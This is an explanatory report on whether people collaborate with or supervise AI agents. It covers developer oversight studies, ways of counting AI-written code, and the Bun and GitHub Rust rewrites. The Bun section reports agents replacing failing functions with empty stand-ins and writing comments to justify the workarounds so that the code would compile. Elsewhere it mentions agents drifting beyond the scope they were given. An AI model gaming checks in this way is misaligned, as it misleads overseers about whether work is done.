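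Others use it because methods for managing people seem to work on agents. In *AI & Humans*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that mixed teams of people and AI will perform best for now. They draw on Anthropic's account of building a research system in which a lead agent assigns work to other agents. The system worked better when the lead agent gave each of them a clear objective, a description of the expected output and limits on the task, much as a manager would. Schneier and Sanders write that the techniques of empathic managers apply to AIs, even though the concept of empathy doesn't. Their evidence is good support for treating an agent as something like a member of staff, but it doesn't show that agents are collaborators, because a manager who gives clear instructions is delegating.

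Part of Shneiderman's objection, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, is that designers who imagine a teammate tend to imitate people and neglect what computers do better. He describes a team that had a rescue robot send its operators text messages about what its camera was "seeing", when they could have learned more, and faster, from the picture itself. This is a good reason not to give a robot a chatty personality, but it has less force against a coding agent that shows its user the working page and a list of the lines it changed.

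Shneiderman's other main objection is that computers are never legally or morally responsible for what they do. In the experiment with the "AI employee" ALEX-3, some managers shifted accountability to the AI when it had a name and a job, which suggests that this is a practical concern. But responsibility is not among Bratman's conditions. He argues that musicians who deny having any obligations to each other could still play in a quartet together. An agent might therefore share the work without being responsible for it, and a company that calls it a collaborator would still need to name the person who is responsible for the result. Shneiderman says that users "should feel fine" about calling their computers teammates, but he objects to designers taking the metaphor literally.

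Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) take a stricter view in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* They argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. A machine may have considerable freedom over the means, but at least one person always chooses the ends. The developer with the delete button fits this description. The agent's discovery about old invoices changed her mind, but she decided on an archive. If similar status means moral agency, however, behaving as better partners would not make agents collaborators, and the dispute is then about what agents are rather than how they work.

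Evans and colleagues also raise a problem that doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. A worker's employer will usually own or operate her AI "co-worker", and the people who set its goals may have interests that differ from hers. Partners can have different motives, as the legislators from rival parties show, but philosophers also recognise that joint activity may stop being shared when one party takes part mainly to manipulate or control the other. If an employer deploys an agent to help with a worker's reports and also, without telling her, to rate her performance, "collaboration" would be a misleading word for it, even if she and the agent worked well together on the reports.

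The philosopher Anna Strasser (2024) looks for a position in between. She calls exchanges with language models "quasi-social" because people bring real social skills to them, and doing so isn't pointless, even though the model is not a full social partner. The term describes the developer's planning conversation well, but it doesn't help an employer decide how to divide the work.

### What studies of "human-AI collaboration" have studied

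Much of the research with "collaboration" in the title concerns something simpler. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviewed 105 articles that tested people making decisions with AI. The reviewers broke each study down into steps, such as the AI predicting an outcome, the person asking for more information, or either side handing over the decision. They found that simple patterns dominated and that the systems gave little support for real interaction. Participants in such studies often just select from menus and click buttons.

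*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023) shows how loosely researchers use the word "collaboration". Several of the pathology studies it covers use the word, but the reviewers classed them as AI-assisted decision-making, in which the AI provides analyses, recommendations or predictions and the person decides.

Both reviews are limited as evidence about agents. The 105 articles date from 2013 to June 2023, before people were delegating long tasks to coding agents. The reviewers also searched for AI-assisted decisions and excluded robotics and gaming, so they were likely to find many cases of AI giving advice and few of people and AI working jointly. The reviews show that a finding about "human-AI collaboration" from those years may be about a doctor reading a recommendation on a screen. Such a finding is little help in judging whether planning with an agent works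 better than briefing it and leaving.

In the same period, Stefik (2023) wrote in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AI* that AIs that could collaborate robustly, as talented people do, remained "out of reach". Agents have become far more capable since then, but companies have mostly used the improvement to let them work longer on their own.

### The case for building AI that works with people

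In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argue that this use of the technology was a choice. They say the dominant view in Silicon Valley is that AI has an internal logic that favours automation, and that success means systems that can do everything a person can do by themselves. They reply that AI, like any technology, can develop in more than one direction. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but object that research devotes too much effort to it, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science.

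Unger and Narayanan's argument is most useful on engineering. They want "white-box" agents that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, because people can only join in a process they can see. Most agents are "black boxes" in the sense that developers judge them by the final output. One obstacle to changing this is a lack of training data. Public code repositories record how programmers got from one version to the next, but there is no comparable public record of how lawyers or doctors work. A model trained only on finished work may learn to produce more of it, but it can't take anyone through the steps.

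Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to output finished programs in machine code that no programmer can read. Programmers would have nothing to edit or discuss. Unger and Narayanan think these agents would replace programmers, whereas agents that write readable code can amplify programmers' abilities. They suspect that many other professions are already in a similar position to the programmers in this imagined world.

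Speed matters too. They write that if someone leaves the room for 20 minutes to think whenever you ask a question, you are at best delegating to him. By that standard, an agent's long turns push its user towards supervision whether she wants it or not. In Amazon's *The modern productivity paradox*, one of the company's research labs says it is building agents to work with people and not to "outthink" them, but stating that aim is not evidence that its products achieve it.

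Those who expect full automation can reply that collaboration is worth having only while the person knows something the AI doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this point. In its model, the value of AI advice depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's, and on whether the person allows for the overlap. For example, a doctor thinks a patient is as likely as not to have a disease, then sees a scan result that is three times as likely if the patient has the disease as if not. The odds of disease are now 3 to 1, a 75% chance. The AI has read the same scan and also reports that the disease is likely. If the doctor treats this report as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by three again and gets 9 to 1, a 90% chance. If she would operate only above 80%, she now operates when she shouldn't.

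In this model, AI assistance is never the best arrangement when the overlap in information is high, and the best choice switches directly from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone. If AI comes to have nearly all the information that professionals have, building systems to keep them involved could make decisions worse. The white-box agenda might speed up that change, because records of how experts work can also be used to train AI to replace them. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records in order to automate.

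This is a strong reply for diagnosis, where the doctor and the AI look at the same scan and the question has a right answer. It's weaker where only the person knows what she wants. An agent can know everything about a company's database and still not know whether the company would rather archive old records or lose them. Someone who expects full automation could say that the agent should ask at the start. That has some support from John Horton and Peyman Shahidi, who found, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, that it's most efficient to group an agent's tasks together, with human input at the beginning and end. But the developer couldn't have answered the question about invoices at the start, because nobody had found them yet. So the dispute depends largely on how often such questions come up during the work, and on whether agents can recognise them and stop.

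### Which conditions current agents meet

Coding agents meet several of the conditions reasonably well and others hardly at all.

| Condition | Do current agents meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to the other party | Mostly | They revise their work when the person objects, but they can run for a long time between her messages. |
| Plans that fit together | Yes, when the two plan jointly | Some developers revise the agent's plan with it until they are satisfied. |
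| Accepting direction | Mostly | The person can interrupt, correct or stop them, though they sometimes fail to follow instructions. |
| Negotiating goals | Partly | They often stop to offer a choice, but usually between approaches to a goal that the person has already set. |
| Showing their own status | Partly | They report and ask questions, but they signal urgency badly. |
| Modelling the other party | Weakly | They have a poor idea of what else the person is doing. |
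| Mutual support | On one side | They help the person with her part, but she has little reason to help them except to get the work done. |
| Commitment to the joint activity | Unclear | They keep working towards a goal, but this may be only because someone instructed them to. |

The low marks for signalling and for modelling the other party come from *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), in which a software engineer compares Anthropic's agents with the ten challenges. Hochstein cites an engineer at Anthropic who compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. Hochstein concludes that the agents aren't good team players, because they don't know enough about the engineer's goals and situation to judge when to interrupt. This is one engineer's complaint about running many agents at once, and a person working with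 a single agent might not notice the problem. Still, it is close to what Klein and colleagues predicted when they compared future agents to a child or a novice.

The hardest question to answer by watching agents is whether they have any commitment to the work. An agent that hits an error, tries another method and carries on through forty actions shows some of the persistence that an intention gives a person. But each traveller to Boston keeps to the plan because the other does, whereas the agent will usually go on building the archive even if the developer loses interest during a turn without saying so.

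People also fail to meet some of these conditions. Under the Basic Compact, anyone who drops out of joint work has to let the others know. A user who stops reading the agent's reports but keeps clicking "approve" has dropped out without telling the agent, which will probably treat each click as agreement.

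## What does a person supervising agents actually do?

Thomas Sheridan, one of the two engineers who proposed the ten levels of automation, also described the work a person still has when a machine carries out the task. He called it supervisory control and had in mind systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. Park and colleagues summarise his account as five stages:

1. Plan: the supervisor learns what the system can do and decides on the goal, the limits and the overall strategy.
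2. Teach: she translates the plan into instructions that the system can execute.
3. Monitor: she watches the system and judges whether it is doing what she intended.
4. Intervene: she revises the instructions or takes more direct control.
5. Learn: she thinks over what happened and uses it to plan better next time.

On a long flight, for example, a pilot chooses a route and an altitude, enters them into the autopilot and watches the instruments. If a storm builds ahead, she can enter a new heading, or switch off the autopilot and fly around the storm by hand. After landing, she considers whether she turned early enough. The stages form two loops. The inner loop runs from Intervene back to Teach each time she changes the instructions. The outer loop runs from Intervene through Learn to the plan for the next flight.

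Park and colleagues wanted to find out whether the five stages still fit the work of supervising a coding agent, because a coding agent chooses its own steps, whereas an autopilot flies the heading the pilot has entered.

### Seven stages for coding agents

The researchers recruited 20 developers through LinkedIn and through university forums and developer communities in South Korea, then dropped one whose usual set-up failed. The other 19 had between 3 and 26 years of experience, and their tasks included fixing order bugs in a trading system and drawing figures for a research paper. They shared their screens and thought aloud as they worked. They then spent about half an hour drawing a diagram of how they supervise agents, choosing the stages and loops themselves.

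Three of the researchers compared the diagrams with what they had seen in the sessions. They drafted a framework after eight participants and checked it against each of the remaining 11, which led them to remove one stage and add one loop. Seven stages remained:

| Stage | What the developer does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits, success criteria and approach, often revising them with the agent | Monitor or Wait |
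| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as it works | Wait or Review, or back to Plan if something is fundamentally wrong |
| Wait | Turns to something else while the agent works | Monitor or Review |
| Review | Inspects the code, runs tests and tries out the result | Teach, Manual Fix, Update Assets or a new Plan |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitor or Wait, then Review |
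| Manual Fix | Makes the correction herself | Review |
| Update Assets (optional) | Records lessons in files that will guide the agent in future | The next Plan |

Sheridan's supervisor plans first and then translates the plan into commands, in a stage called Teach. Developers write plans in ordinary language that an agent can act on directly, so only corrections still need a separate Teach stage. As one participant said, "the planning itself was the teaching". Sheridan also counted checking the results as part of monitoring, but the developers treated it as a separate job. A plan never captures everything its author wants, so the agent guesses the rest, and some of those guesses become visible only when the work is finished.

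The researchers added Wait because participants explicitly distinguished it from monitoring. Some participants used the time to brief another agent. It makes sense to treat waiting as a stage of supervision, even though nobody is watching the agent, because what a developer puts in the plan determines whether she can safely leave, and whatever she misses while away gives her more to review.

Update Assets replaces Learn. A pilot can keep the lessons of a flight in her head, but a developer also needs to pass hers on to the agent, which may not retain a correction between sessions. She does this by writing the correction into an instruction file or the project's documentation. This is part of what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, the work of managing agents, which also includes building tools to monitor them.

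Before participants drew their diagrams, the researchers explained Sheridan's five stages and told them that following the stages was optional. This explanation may have influenced the stages that match Sheridan's. The departures from his scheme are more convincing, because participants came up with them after seeing his stages, which didn't include them.

### One task through the seven stages

One participant moved a blog's data to PostgreSQL, a widely used database. A similar task, with invented details, shows how the stages connect.

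A developer asks an agent to copy every post and comment from her company's blog into a new database, keep each post's web address, and leave the old database untouched. She will consider the job done when both databases hold the same number of posts and all the tests pass. The agent asks whether to copy unpublished drafts. She had forgotten about them, so she adds them to the plan.

She monitors the first few minutes to check that the agent is reading from a backup and not the live site. Once the copying starts, she plans a different job with a second agent while she waits. When she returns, the tests pass and the numbers match. She also opens a few posts as part of her review and finds that one from Monday morning now carries Sunday's date. The agent converted the times to universal time, which is nine hours behind Seoul, and the site displays them without converting them back.

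She teaches the agent by explaining the problem, and watches while it changes the code. On her second review the dates are right, but a page heading has a typo. She fixes it by hand, because describing it would take longer, and reloads the page to check. Finally, she updates her assets by adding a line about time zones to the project's instruction file, so she won't have to explain the problem again during the next migration.

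The developer has typed one word of the finished code, so her share of the output is close to zero. She has also reviewed the work three times and found an error that her own tests didn't cover.

### What developers find hard, and how they manage it

Forty minutes is too short to show how people supervise agents over weeks or months. Park and colleagues therefore used the seven stages to analyse discussions in three Reddit communities between mid-May and mid-August 2026. They collected 41,757 posts, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones and tag passages about any of the stages. They studied 102 of the threads with the most tagged passages, which together contained 12,912 comments.

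They marked 1,114 quotations in the first 30 threads. A third of these concerned Review, while 230 concerned Update Assets, 204 Plan and only 73 Monitor. These figures show what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. Because the model selected threads by looking for the seven stages, this exercise couldn't show whether developers also do things outside those stages.

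Three demands on developers recurred at different stages. They have to keep the agent to what they intended, because it may add features nobody requested or change the criteria for success as it works. One developer described "scope drift over long sessions", in which the agent makes fix after fix that builds on its own earlier assumptions. Developers also have to insist on quality, since working code can still be repetitive or hard to maintain. And they have to keep understanding a codebase they are no longer writing.

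One strategy is to put more effort into the plan. Developers list what the agent must not do as well as what it should, or name the only files it may touch. Some have the agent interview them until nothing is unclear, and others ask two models to criticise each other's plans. With a good plan, developers can wait instead of monitoring the agent, and one developer described agents that ran for days without interruption.

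People who supervise agents also hand some of that work to other agents. One developer has models from several companies audit each other's work, because each model misses different problems. Another runs separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, after finding that a single general review tends to produce generic advice. A third built a relay that passes messages between two agents and freezes the exchange if anything odd happens, so that a person can look.

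Finally, developers turn repeated instructions into reusable files and programs. One developer requires the agent to record every mistake it makes in a file. Others use hooks, small programs that run automatically at a fixed point, for example to test the code after every edit. A hook runs every time, even late in a long session, when an agent may stop following a written rule.

These strategies can work against one another. If other agents do the reviewing, the developer has less to read, but she also learns less about the code. Some developers keep certain jobs for themselves for this reason. One periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". Park and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the strategies leads to better software, so their study is evidence only of what developers do.

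### Four forms of oversight

A year before the Reddit discussions, three Microsoft researchers had asked developers similar questions. For Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 experienced users of coding agents gave interviews of about an hour each in July and August 2025. The researchers use "oversight" for the everyday work of keeping an agent on course, which is broader than the power to correct or stop it. They found four forms:

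- Control set in advance: the developer uses settings and standing instructions to limit what the agent can do, for example with a list of things it must never delete.
- Joint planning: the developer and the agent agree on an approach and break the task into small pieces. Sometimes the developer writes a key piece of code for the agent to build on.
- Live monitoring: the developer watches the agent work and steps in if it goes off course or gets stuck.
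- Review afterwards: the developer checks the finished work and corrects it or asks the agent to.

Half of the activities on this list happen before the agent starts the task. Earlier research mostly treated oversight as reacting to an agent or judging its output, so it missed much of the work. The researchers present the division by time as a way of organising their findings. It comes partly from their interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run.

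The four forms fit the seven stages fairly well. Control set in advance and joint planning cover much of Plan and Update Assets, and review afterwards includes Teach and Manual Fix. Both teams count joint planning as supervision.

Joint planning is hard because developers can't always tell in advance how much detail an agent needs. One participant gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write a program that always stops at T, whereas a good programmer would realise the length of the stop should be adjustable.

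The developers interviewed in 2025 rarely monitored their agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had divided the work into such small tasks that an agent finished quickly and a glance was enough. Some of Park and colleagues' participants also left their agents unwatched, but they did so because the agents could work alone for so long. A developer who ignores an agent for an afternoon has much more to catch up on than one who ignores it for two minutes.

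Correcting an agent partway through could also be ineffective. One developer found that new instructions didn't get it back on track and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. When people had the agent correct its work after it had finished, they felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts while fixing the problem.

People reviewed code more or less thoroughly depending on what it was for. One participant read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. Many took shortcuts, such as assuming the agent had done what its plan said, which raises the question of whether supervision catches errors.

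Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for Microsoft, which sells coding agents. The researchers hadn't intended this, but developers elsewhere were wary of confidentiality agreements. Interviews also depend on people describing their own habits accurately, and someone who claims to read every line may skim some. Park and colleagues could see what participants did, so their sessions are better evidence on that point, although being watched may have made participants more careful.

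### How far the role has spread beyond software

Safety researchers have argued since the early 1980s that automation changes the kind of work people do and does not simply reduce it, and Hochstein applies this idea to AI agents. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study of more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, provides evidence of this change in other professions. According to MIT Sloan, the MIT team interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025. Across the uses of generative AI they studied, the person's role shifted from doing a task towards supervising it. The researchers compare this to machinists, who once operated a mill by hand and now oversee one that runs a computer program.

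Doctors, for example, check notes that AI has written from a recording of the patient's visit, and some customer service staff oversee a bot's conversation with a customer instead of talking to the customer themselves. At the investment firm MFS, the plan was for AI to draft answers to prospective clients' questions from material the firm had already approved. Staff would then edit the draft instead of gathering answers from experts around the company, as they had done before.

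Several of these changes were still plans. Armstrong and Shah write that jobs would involve more supervision if the companies' AI applications succeeded, which is weaker than finding that employees had already moved into new roles. Most of the tools were not agents, and the companies began to discuss agents only near the end of the research. A doctor who corrects an AI-written note does something like Review and Manual Fix, but she has little to plan and nothing to wait for. The study covers mainly large, established firms, which tend to change slowly, and Google helped fund it.

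Supervising can be a good job or a poor one. Armstrong and Shah point out that nuclear plant operators generally have interesting, well-paid work, while people who mind automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Armstrong and Shah expect a similar range with AI, from tedious checking of generated text to skilled troubleshooting, and think employers have much choice over which kind of job they create.

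More recently, Anthropic conducted 66 anonymous, face-to-face interviews at 58 companies (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*). The researchers wanted a wide range of companies, not a representative sample, so they included hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers.

Some of the people in these interviews had delegated work they couldn't fully supervise. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes quality inspectors at a chemical plant who had no programming experience but used AI to build a program that monitors filtration rates. They learned from Claude that the language they were using was called Python. People in that position can plan and can review the program by trying it out, but they can hardly inspect the code or repair it by hand. An operations director at a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard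 in the same way, but gave up after working out the costs.

Others passed the reviewing on to their colleagues. Interviewees spoke of "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that a heavy user sends to the IT team without much thought. Sending them takes seconds, while the recipients may need more than ten minutes to work out what the sender wants. This looks efficient if only the sender's time is measured, because the recipients are doing the Review stage.

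Companies can also have an agent do the reviewing. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a firm that cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent began checking documents against the firm's approval rules. Moving people from doing a task to checking it may therefore be temporary where the checks follow clear rules.

Neely calls a vendor's interviews with its own customers "a signal rather than a census". All 58 companies use Claude, so the sample leaves out any that tried it and gave up. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its products are useful, which makes its less flattering findings, such as the grenades, easier to believe. Managers also can't tell any interviewer what their staff have hidden from them. One executive discovered that employees were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to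 spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs.

Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, although only two described eliminating a job that someone held. Less hiring could affect supervision later, because people often learn to judge a kind of work by doing it. One company decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. But Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending those queries. Law firms in the study offer one possible solution. Now that AI can write some first drafts, junior lawyers review them alongside senior ones to develop the judgment they will need to review drafts on their own.

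## What does it mean that AI wrote most of the code or text?

By output share, the agent did practically all of the work of moving the company's blog to a new database, since the developer typed only one word of the code. The calculation is a simple division:

output share = units that AI produced ÷ all units produced

The hard part of measuring AI's share is choosing a unit to count and deciding which units AI produced. Companies and researchers do this in different ways, often without publishing their method, so two percentages for the same code can be far apart.

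### Four ways to count

One way to measure AI's share of code is to count characters in the programmer's editor, where a tool suggests the next few words or lines and records which suggestions she accepts. In June 2024, Google's researchers reported a share of about 50%, which they calculated by dividing the accepted characters by the sum of accepted and typed characters, leaving out anything the programmer had pasted. This method overcounts AI's part when the programmer accepts a suggestion and rewrites it a minute later. It also gives AI a lot of credit for boilerplate, the standard passages that programs need but that take little thought to write. It undercounts AI's part when she pastes code from a chatbot or when an agent edits the files directly.

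A company can also count merged lines. Merging adds a change to the shared version of a program, so this rule ignores drafts that nobody kept. But the company needs a record of who wrote each line, and it must decide whom to credit for a line that the agent wrote and a person corrected. The rule also counts code that someone deletes soon afterwards. Willison (2025) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who reported that in thirty days he had added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, all with Claude Code. The code grew by 2,000 lines. If a colleague had added 2,000 lines by hand and removed none, AI's share of the added lines would be about 95%, but its share of the growth would be 50%.

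People outside a company usually can't see its logs, but anyone can search public code for commits (saved sets of changes) that name an agent as co-author. Counting these commits is a crude measure because one in which the agent changed a single line counts the same as one it wrote entirely. The count also misses agents whose users have turned off the co-author label, and autocomplete, which doesn't add one.

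Most prose has no such record, so researchers use detectors, programs that check text for statistical patterns typical of AI. Detectors can flag plain human writing and miss AI text that someone has reworked. They also analyse only the wording, so they may flag an argument that a person worked out herself and had AI write up, and probably won't flag one she took entirely from AI and put in her own words.

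The share of code attributed to AI depends on the rule used to count it. In a hypothetical week of programming, a developer and an agent merge 1,000 lines in ten commits, nine of which carry the agent's mark. The agent wrote 700 of the lines, 300 of them boilerplate, and the developer then edited 100 of the agent's other 400.

| Counting rule | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that carry the agent's mark | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% |
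| Lines the agent wrote first | 700 ÷ 1,000 | 70% |
| The same, but edited lines go to the developer | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| The same again, without boilerplate | 300 ÷ 700 | 43% |

All four rules also ignore whether anyone would have done the work without AI. If a team keeps writing 1,000 lines a week by hand and has an agent add 4,000 lines of tools that the team would never have built, AI's output share rises from zero to 80%. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic gives an example of work that it says people would not otherwise have done. Claude made more than 800 fixes in one month to reduce a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

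### What the companies have stated

Anthropic has published the clearest rule for counting AI-written code. It reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written "more than 80% of the code we merge into Anthropic's codebase". The figure is the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its attribution system has gaps and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have also estimated 90% or more, but those estimates included scripts and experimental code.

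Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his prediction that AI would write 90% of code had come true within the company, but added that this applied to "many teams" and "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that a minority of teams had reached about 90% of merged lines and that the company's average was more like 50%. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, drew partly on other sources, so its 50% is an informed estimate rather than a company statistic.

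AI can write 80% of a company's code without having taken over 80% of what people once wrote, because the total amount of code can grow. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times the 2024 amount of code each day. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times the engineer's entire output in 2024. That doesn't prove that engineers type more than they used to, since some of that 20% is automatically generated or is Claude's own work that the system missed. Anthropic writes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

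Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share at "well over 30%" and explained that he meant code for which people had accepted AI's suggestions. He didn't say whether a whole change counted if it included just one accepted suggestion. A few months before his first statement, Google's researchers had reported a share about twice as high, but for characters in the editor. A different denominator might explain the gap, because new code also includes whatever engineers paste.

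Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was less precise in April 2025, when he said AI had written "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories for some of its projects. He did not explain how the code was counted. If he meant all the code stored there, including code from before AI could program, AI's share of new code must have been much higher. Both executives spoke before companies gave agents long tasks on a large scale, so their figures are a poor guide to late 2026.

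The available claim about OpenAI comes from its staff, not the company. In January 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported statements by engineers at both companies about their own work. Cherny, for example, said he had written no code himself for more than two months. Such statements may be more reliable than a company average, because programmers hardly need a counting rule to know that they have stopped typing code. But they can't replace that average, because the engineers who announce that they have stopped are unlikely to be typical.

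### Estimates from outside the companies

Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions, the small named blocks that make up a program, in Python code. This let them estimate AI's share without relying on companies or on marks left by agents. For training examples, they had one language model describe functions that people had written and another write new versions from the descriptions. They then ran the classifier on millions of commits to GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is stored. They estimated that by the end of 2024, AI was writing roughly 30% of new Python functions by contributors in the United States, and less in the other countries they studied.

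An estimate like this depends on how often the detector is wrong. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. The share it measures is then:

measured share = 0.80 × true share + 0.05 × (1 − true share)

For 1,000 functions, the results are:

| True AI share | AI functions flagged | Human functions flagged | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
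| 10% | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 12.5% |
| 20% | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 20% |
| 60% | 480 of 600 | 20 of 400 | 50% |

The same detector overestimates AI use when it is rare and underestimates it when it is common. When actual use is 20%, the two kinds of error cancel out. Researchers who know both error rates can correct the detector's figure, in this case by subtracting 5 percentage points and dividing by 0.75, which changes 12.5% to 10% and 50% to 60%.

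Researchers can measure a detector's false alarms fairly easily by running it on code written before language models existed, where every flag is a mistake. It is harder to measure how much AI-written code the detector misses, because that changes with each new model. With a constant false alarm rate of 5%, if the true share of AI-written code rises from 50% to 60% while the proportion of it that the detector catches falls from 80% to 60%, the measured share drops from 42.5% to 38%. AI use would then appear to be declining when it was growing. Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness if programmers in one country use models whose code the detector catches less often.

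Counts of agents' activity on GitHub are more recent, but they don't measure how much of the code AI wrote. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. This measures how widely people use agents, since a project can have agent activity even if people write nearly all of its code. GitHub's *Copilot*, a company post about its AI assistant, puts Copilot's contribution at 1.2 million pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes) a month. We can't calculate a share from this figure without the total number of pull requests, and some of the proposals may never be merged.

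According to Anthropic, the number of commits on GitHub has also grown, from about one billion in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by mid-2026, roughly 14 times the 2025 weekly average. Part of the increase may come from agents, which can save their changes far more often than people do. In one project, agents made 695 commits in an hour.

### Two rewrites that AI wrote almost entirely

That project was a rewrite of Bun, a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Bun was mainly 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, and their mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents did this in 11 days in May 2026, with Sumner as the one engineer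 supervising. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of one of its models.

Sumner made two large decisions at the start. He chose to replace everything at once, because a gradual change would need a lot of temporary code, and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old so that his team could still maintain it. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He had agents work out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory, and read over the result himself. Before starting on all 1,448 files, he tried the process on three.

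At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy would write or fix some code, two others would look for reasons it was wrong, and another would apply the corrections. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading what they produced and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the main run, agents began using version-control commands that interfered with one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

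He could trust this process because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks. The suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it also worked on the new version. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were not being skipped, tried the program himself, and compared much of the old and new code side by side. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one case, an agent had left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000.

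Sumner's output share was close to zero, but his decisions and corrections determined whether the agents produced a working program. Much of the human contribution also came before the translation project, and output share misses it by counting translated code as new. Sumner had written the first version of Bun by hand over a year, before language models could help, and the agents used the existing program as their specification.

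The rewrite is also a clear example of AI doing work that people would not otherwise have done. Sumner estimates that without AI it would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. "We never would've done that," he writes. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices.

Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, doubts that the work was finished in 11 days. By 27 July, ten weeks after the merge, Bun had not published a numbered release with the new code, and open pull requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The delay doesn't show that the rewrite failed, because Sumner had made clear that merging the code did not mean releasing it, and Claude Code had been running on the new version since June. But the backlog matters for counting, because a share of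 merged lines leaves out those 2,475 pull requests, although somebody may have to examine them.

GitHub's rewrite was larger and more gradual. The company moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that GitHub couldn't have afforded the job before agents. He replaced one component at a time and kept the product running throughout. The rewrite took 128 pull requests over about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), and the team published 135 releases during the work. By Toub's own accounting, reported by Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), it took about $120,000 for the AI and three weeks of his time.

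GitHub promoted this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls the headline true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that let programs in other languages use the new software. Jovanović also points out that no person read all 800,000 lines. Toub could hardly have done so in three weeks, since it would have meant reading more than 50,000 lines every working day. People did review the code, but they must have relied heavily on tests and on choosing what to read.

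In both projects, the old program gave agents a standard to work towards. Checking can be much harder when a system is in constant use and customers depend on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes rewriting such a system, the service through which customers' software reaches Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, and by output share the job was then nearly complete. Establishing that the new version behaved like the original was harder. The company did this by comparing the two versions and having teams of agents track down the differences.

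### Where the percentage is useful

The share of output written by AI is most useful for tracking one organisation over time under one counting rule. At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Differences in how boilerplate or edited lines are counted could not account for a change that large, so it is good evidence that engineers there now type much less of the code they merge.

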